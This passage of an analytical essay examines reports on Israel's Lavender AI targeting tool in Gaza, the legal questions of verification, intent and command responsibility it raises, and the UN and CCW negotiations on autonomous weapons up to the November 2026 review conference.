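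The denial about prediction is hard to reconcile with a lecture that the head of Unit 8200's AI centre gave at Tel Aviv University in 2023. He described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that it had identified Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, and added that people made the final decisions. He did not call the tool Lavender, and it may have been a different or earlier system.

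Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless*, suggests that the two accounts are compatible. In his reading, the military describes the tools' design and the intended procedure, while the officers describe what happened in the first weeks of a war that began with a shock. Elliott points out that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review. A directive that requires an independent examination is also consistent with a very short one if nobody specifies what it must include.

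Elliott argues that the process was rushed, citing the air force's figures of 3,600 targets in the first hundred hours, or 36 an hour. He guesses that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at a time, which would give each of them about 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied beneath the article that the law does not require a lawyer to review every file, that intelligence and operations staff rightly work together, and that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony too readily. Cox thought it equally reasonable to conclude that the IDF was using technology to comply with the law. He is right that the staffing estimate cannot prove a violation. The figures also come from the war's first days, before the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so they are evidence of general haste rather than of how anyone reviewed those names.

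The officers also disagree about the timing. One said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two. Another said tens of thousands of marked people went into the tracking systems a few weeks later, once ground troops had entered Gaza. The 20-second check may have been the main safeguard for most of the 37,000 or for far fewer. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access to the systems.

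### Later evidence

In 2025 the New York Times reported that new Israeli AI tools, some of them built with reservists from large technology companies, had at times led to mistaken identifications and civilian deaths. The controversy intensified greatly in September 2026, when the Venice film festival showed the documentary *NAZA*. Its title is the Hebrew acronym for the number of civilians the military expects a strike to kill. *NAZA*, directed by Abraham and Szor (2026), presents the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. It draws on 24 anonymous testimonies, four times as many as the 2024 article, but Abraham worked on both, so the film is not independent confirmation.

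On 11 September the IDF objected that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the military. By 1 October, according to i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), it was describing them as junior intelligence personnel, which concedes that they had served. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, also doubts that they had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The Guardian answers that some had taken part in the final approval of strikes, and that it had compared their testimony with leaked classified documents and investigations of individual strikes. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026) reports both positions.

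Israeli officials' account has moved closer to the officers'. In 2024 the military denied using AI to incriminate people, though it accepted that "auxiliary tools" assisted officers in doing so. In September 2026, unnamed security officials told Elisha Ben Kimon of ynet (2026, in Hebrew) that the army does use various algorithms for incrimination. They said that at least two people are involved before any strike: an intelligence officer approves the target, and then a commander in the operations branch approves the attack. A senior military source also said that the permitted number of civilian deaths rises with the rank of the approving officer, to a few dozen at most. He called a witness's claim of an approval for 500 deaths baseless. His limit is consistent with the 15 or 20 deaths that the officers reported for junior militants, but not with the hundreds they reported for senior commanders.

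The IDF maintains that AI never selected targets autonomously and that commanders authorised every strike. Abraham's sources had not disputed that strikes were authorised, but complained that authorisation took seconds. A second approver helps little if both people see the same score. The most useful fact would be how often officers rejected Lavender's recommendations and why, but i24NEWS reports that the military has not said how often they did.

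### Whether the law can reach anyone

Additional Protocol I requires those who plan an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the treaty, but lawyers widely regard this duty as customary law, which binds every state. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an army repelling an assault may check less than one planning a strike for the following night. This makes the 20-second check harder to defend, because the army mostly waited for the men on Lavender's list to arrive home, and an analyst could have tried to find out who was now using the phone. The argument for the check is that feasibility has to take account of tens of thousands of enemy fighters, and that the army had tested its method before relying on it. *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer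 Rehak on netzpolitik.org, discusses an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

The protocol also says that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian. It gives no percentage, and few lawyers would read it as demanding certainty. But a 10% average covers very different cases, from a man with a very high score and an informant's report against him to one who passed the threshold only because someone lowered it that morning. The presumption applies to each of them separately, and a reviewer who sees neither the score's basis nor the raw intelligence cannot tell which cases are doubtful. Supporters of the statistical approach reply that human analysts also make mistakes, perhaps more after a massacre. They may be right, but the article mentions no test comparing analysts with Lavender.

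A failure to verify is not automatically a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) punishes intentionally directing attacks at civilians, and an officer who believes that the man in the house is a militant does not intend that. For a single name on Lavender's list, that belief would be right nine times out of ten. But if each name has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that a hundred names contain no mistake is about 1 in 38,000. A commander who adopted the whole list therefore knows that the army will attack civilians, mistaking them for fighters.

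It is unsettled whether this knowledge amounts to criminal intent. The ICC's statute covers a person who is aware that a consequence "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which seems to fit the commander. But every army knows that it will misidentify some people, and a rule that made all such knowledge criminal would outlaw most air campaigns. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for attacks on civilians, but judges and scholars generally read the ICC's statute as requiring more. A prosecutor might have a stronger case based on the reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, because launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm is a separate crime, which can be proved without showing that Lavender misidentified the target. The IDF denies that it set such allowances by category.

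Command responsibility makes superiors liable if they knew, or should have known, that their forces were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. A reviewer who honestly believed the list may not have committed one, in which case the commander would not be liable under it either. Prosecutors would then have to charge the commander directly, for ordering the attacks or for committing a crime through other people. The ICC's statute allows the second charge even when those other people are not criminally responsible.

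This is the legal side of the accountability gap. After a wrongful strike, the reviewer can point to the order to accept the list. The commander can point to the 90% test and the officers who approved each strike, and the developer can say that a commander treated an auxiliary tool's output as a final answer. Each excuse has some merit, but they don't cover the same decisions. Someone accepted a one-in-ten error rate, removed the duty to look at the evidence, reduced the review to a check of sex and ended the enquiries after strikes. If the officers described them correctly, these were orders or protocols, and an investigator with access to the army's records could find out who issued them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a person with enough knowledge and opportunity to act otherwise, and whoever read the sample's results and approved the lists had both.

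The reply works less well for decisions that nobody treated as important at the time. Data scientists chose the labels, officers moved the threshold from day to day, and a fairly junior man added 1,200 people to the tracking system. A commander who had heard that the system was "90% accurate" might not have known that the definition of an operative had since widened. There may have been no one person responsible for the results of these decisions, although commanders could have prevented that by requiring a new test and a signature for every change.

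The IDF told the Guardian that it investigates "exceptional incidents", without saying whether that included the decision to adopt the lists. Investigating unusual strikes is a poor way to review a rule that produced thousands of ordinary ones. In November 2024 the ICC issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. The published charges centre on depriving civilians of food, water and medicine, and the court's summary does not mention Lavender. In October 2026 Netanyahu called for the prosecution of people involved in the documentary *NAZA*. His letter cited security offences and criminal defamation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu demands investigation into 'NAZA' documentary participants*. The threat of prosecution gives officers who could explain who wrote the rules a strong reason to keep quiet.

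## The cases in United Nations debates on autonomous weapons

States have been discussing new rules at the United Nations since 2014, mostly in talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Every member state has a vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on the subject are not binding. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) can produce binding protocols, but its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. From 2024 to 2026, a CCW body called the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible instrument on LAWS.

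### The General Assembly resolutions

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons, 78/241, on 22 December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) asked the Secretary-General to collect views on these weapons, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to report at the next annual session. The United States voted in favour, and Arab News' *U.N. General Assembly adopts 1st resolution on autonomous weapons* (2023) lists Russia, India, Belarus and Mali as the opponents. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the draft that autumn, Russia's delegate complained that it sought to undermine what states had created under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023).

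The Secretary-General's report came out in August 2024. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, it reflected 58 submissions from more than 73 countries and another 33 from civil society groups and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

The UN General Assembly responded on 2 December 2024 with resolution 79/62, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It called on the GGE to finish its work, preferably by the end of 2025, and arranged two days of consultations in New York, open to all states. The resolution passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, and the abstainers included Israel, China, India and Iran, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Resolution 79/L.77 adopted by the General Assembly on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

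In its first resolution, in 2023, the Assembly only asked for views on the role of humans. Its second, in 2024, went a little further by stressing the importance of that role for responsibility, accountability and compliance with international law. Neither text contains the phrase "meaningful human control" or specifies what a person must do before an attack, so even an officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has a role in the use of force.

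Neither resolution names signature strikes, SKYNET or Lavender. The Assembly adopted the first more than three months before Abraham's article on Lavender appeared, but it adopted the second eight months after the article. Signature strikes and SKYNET had been public for years by then.

### Where the cases came up

UN officials and experts responded quickly to the reports about Lavender, but not as part of drafting weapons rules. On 5 April 2024, two days after the article appeared, Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters that he was deeply troubled by reports that Israel's military was using AI to identify targets in Gaza. He said that life-and-death decisions affecting whole families should not be left to algorithms. Later that month, a group of UN human rights experts named Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" in a statement on the destruction of homes in Gaza. Both Guterres and the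 experts treated the reports as an issue of Israel's conduct of the war in Gaza.

UN bodies had treated signature strikes separately from autonomous weapons from the start. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote one report on armed drones and another on lethal autonomous robots. Human rights bodies remained the main forum for debating whom a remotely piloted drone may kill, while states took the question of robots to the CCW, where talks began in 2014. The talks on autonomy therefore had no obvious place for analysts' errors in choosing drone targets, and even less for SKYNET, which nobody has shown to be connected to actual strikes.

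Neither the GGE's draft of December 2025 nor the working paper the ICRC submitted in August 2026 names any of the three cases. The GGE works by consensus, which gives drafters a practical reason to leave them out. The United States and Israel are both parties to the CCW, and either could have blocked a text that used its own operations as a warning.

### Whether approval takes a system outside the definition

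Even a delegation willing to name Lavender would have had trouble showing that it belonged in talks on LAWS. Paragraph 25 of the GGE's final report describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In all three cases, human steps came between the analysis and any known attack, so on a plain reading none of the three is a LAWS.

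Under the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), whether a weapon counted as autonomous could depend on when a person approved the attack. A system still counted as autonomous if a person had only set the parameters of the target. For example, a drone that attacked everyone whose score was above 80 would still be autonomous, even though a commander had picked the number. If an officer then spent 20 seconds confirming the sex of each target, the drone would arguably no longer be autonomous, although the officer had added almost nothing to the commander's decision.

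Aurel Sari writes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the final wording may cover more than it first appears to. Earlier drafts required a system's components to be "functionally integrated". A weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have met that test, since the battery can fire without it. The final text requires only that the components operate together, and whether it applies depends on what they can do. Software that analyses sensor data might then count as part of a LAWS because it could feed a network that includes an autonomous weapon. Similarly, a system that can attack alone might remain a LAWS even while its users choose to approve each strike. Neither reading obviously covers Lavender as the officers described it, because the software produced names and people had to arrange the attacks.

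Mitt Regan, a legal scholar at Georgetown University, argues that the international debate has focused too narrowly on whether a person is involved in selecting and engaging the target. His abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026), describes an AI-enabled weapon as a sociotechnical system, in which people, machines and institutional rules together produce the outcome. Decision-support tools influence several stages of targeting before anyone approves a strike. Applying this approach to Lavender would mean looking at the training labels, the threshold and the order that freed officers from examining the raw intelligence.

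An exemption based on approval also creates a loophole: if a nominal check is enough, an army can avoid the rules by adding a button and assigning someone to press it. Article 36 had already objected to this kind of control.

Still, there are good reasons to treat decision support separately. The CCW regulates weapons, and a ranked list of names is a form of intelligence. If every tool that influenced a strike counted as part of a weapon, the rules would extend to maps and personnel databases, and negotiations that had already taken more than a decade would become harder. Decision support also needs different safeguards from autonomous weapons. Under the December draft, states were to limit the area, duration and number of a LAWS's attacks and make sure they could deactivate it in time. These limits suit a machine operating alone but would have done little to help Lavender's reviewers. These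 are reasons to write different rules for decision support, but not to leave it unregulated.

The UN General Assembly has a separate process in which states could write such rules. Its 2024 *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* covers military AI more broadly and refers to the need for complementarity with the LAWS talks. A follow-up resolution in 2025 provided for three days of discussion among member states in 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, opposed the new one, as did Israel, Russia, North Korea and Burundi. The United States and Israel, the countries responsible for signature strikes, SKYNET and Lavender, therefore voted against the process that would most naturally cover these practices. The American delegation objected that the 2025 resolution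 risked leading towards global governance of the technology, a path it called "unwelcome and unhelpful".

The separation creates problems even for states that support both processes. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warned that they might be missing an opportunity to align the discussions on autonomous weapons with those on military AI. An army may use the same software to recommend targets to an officer one year and to guide an autonomous drone the next. If the rules for each use come from different negotiations, the officer's duties could change completely when someone alters a setting.

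### How the draft changed

Although the GGE was writing rules for LAWS, its December 2025 draft addressed several problems also found in the three cases. It stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to ensure compliance with international law. States were also to take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias", provide understandable interfaces, and train staff in what the systems could and could not do. Most of these provisions used "should" rather than "must". The draft also recommended restricting LAWS to military objects, which would have ruled out an autonomous version of Lavender because Lavender targeted people.

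The GGE resumed work in Geneva on 2 March 2026. Varella (2026), reporting for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, called the session the beginning of the end of the group's three-year mandate. By then, concern about AI-assisted, semi-autonomous weapons extended to the fighting in Iran and the Gulf as well as Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the GGE, warned during the session that technology would overtake states if they waited. The reports from Iran added urgency to the talks, but, as with Lavender, the systems involved would probably fall outside the definition the group was negotiating if a person had authorised each attack.

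Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of NGOs, told the March session that automation bias threatened meaningful human control. It also wanted the draft to refer to "algorithmic bias" instead of just "bias". It argued that states could reduce this bias but never eliminate it, and therefore favoured a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

By July the restriction to military objects had gone. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a narrower version that would limit LAWS to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. Unlike a tank, a bus that carried soldiers yesterday may carry civilians today. The ICRC also proposed prohibiting any LAWS that is triggered by the presence of people or uses a target profile that represents them. A score built from a person's phone calls and travel seems to be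 such a profile, but the ban would apply only if the weapon were autonomous.

The July draft required the workings of LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, which would also have helped reviewers. An explainable system might show an officer that it had flagged a man because he changed phones often, a reason the officer could then check. Traceability would help an investigator find out which data or settings had contributed to a mistake.

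The GGE's last session opened on 31 August. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that, on the final scheduled day, American and Russian opposition had left diplomats doubtful that the states would agree. That evening, delegates stopped the clock and moved to another room. The session's report is dated 4 September, but they finished it in the early hours of the 5th.

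According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Tan Jingjing of Xinhua (2026, in Chinese), the text changed while cameras were off and after civil society observers had left the room. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and they proposed amendments too quickly for smaller delegations to keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the same newspaper's finding that the two countries forced out a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Of the reported cuts, this one bears most directly on Lavender, but the instrument covered only systems that attack without an operator's intervention, so the deleted clause cannot be assumed to have governed Lavender.

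According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the final text also lost its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, to ethical considerations, and to the design and development of weapons. The Russian and American delegations succeeded in narrowing its scope from international law to international humanitarian law. That change would matter for attacks like signature strikes because it leaves out human rights law, which Heller found to be the more demanding standard.

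The requirement for human judgement and control survived in substance, but its exact wording was in dispute until the end. In a statement to the final session, Human Rights Watch urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", because attaching it only to judgement leaves room to argue that a machine may exercise control. When In den Bosch presented the outcome the following week, he spoke of "such control and human judgment", according to an automatic transcript published as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's uses the December draft's term "context-appropriate".

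It is less clear whether the clause on automation bias survived. Human Rights Watch does not list it among the deletions, and In den Bosch said that the report still contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk. But the Human Rights Watch list also omits the requirement for people to review AI-selected targets, which the Washington Post reported as deleted, so the list is evidently incomplete and is only weak evidence that the clause survived.

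At the September meeting that prepared the review conference, Russia's delegate said that existing humanitarian law already applied in full, that he saw no convincing case for additional restrictions, and that LAWS could reduce the harm done in war. He accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose what form it took. On that view, an army could describe a 20-second check as its chosen form of control, and opponents would have to show that existing law required more.

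The United States also prefers to leave controls to individual states, according to the Guardian, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The Pentagon was updating its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons at the time, after President Trump ordered it in June to do so within 90 days. Tan notes that several of the directive's provisions, including reliance on human judgement to check systems, resembled those removed in Geneva. The timing suggests why American diplomats might not have wanted the old standards in an international text, but it does not prove their motive.

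Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, but called the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations. Anyone investigating a wrongful strike would want to see the source code and training data, but Türkiye insisted on the closing day, according to a UN transcript, that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share them.

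### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. By then a majority of the treaty's parties wanted to negotiate. In September 2025 Brazil had spoken for 42 states that considered the GGE's text a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 parties to the CCW. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that its own tally had reached 98.

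These states differed over how fast to negotiate. An Irish-led group of 50 states, including France, Germany and Brazil, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also pressed for a treaty within one year. Britain did not join the Irish-led statement. It had welcomed the GGE's report in September and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support.

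The conference lost time from the start because Russia blocked the agenda on Monday. A clear majority still supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal changed during the week. By Thursday evening, all its operative parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use to mark text that is not agreed. On Friday afternoon the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand. That night it became an instrument with "binding and non-binding" elements.

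At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of them, and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow permitting any negotiations. The words were gone from the text by 3:30, and the conference closed shortly before 5 a.m., according to the Guardian's account in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

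States gave themselves two more years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not decide whether it will be legally binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that others might see it less positively. Guterres had wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin in 2026. The new mandate does at least keep Russia and the United States in the talks, and states could still turn the eventual instrument into a protocol, though either country can block that.

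Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the CCW. States negotiated the bans on anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) that way after the CCW's consensus rule had held them back. A new treaty made outside the CCW could define its subject more broadly and set standards for systems whose targets a person approves. But the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined either of the earlier treaties, and a new one would not bind them unless they joined it.
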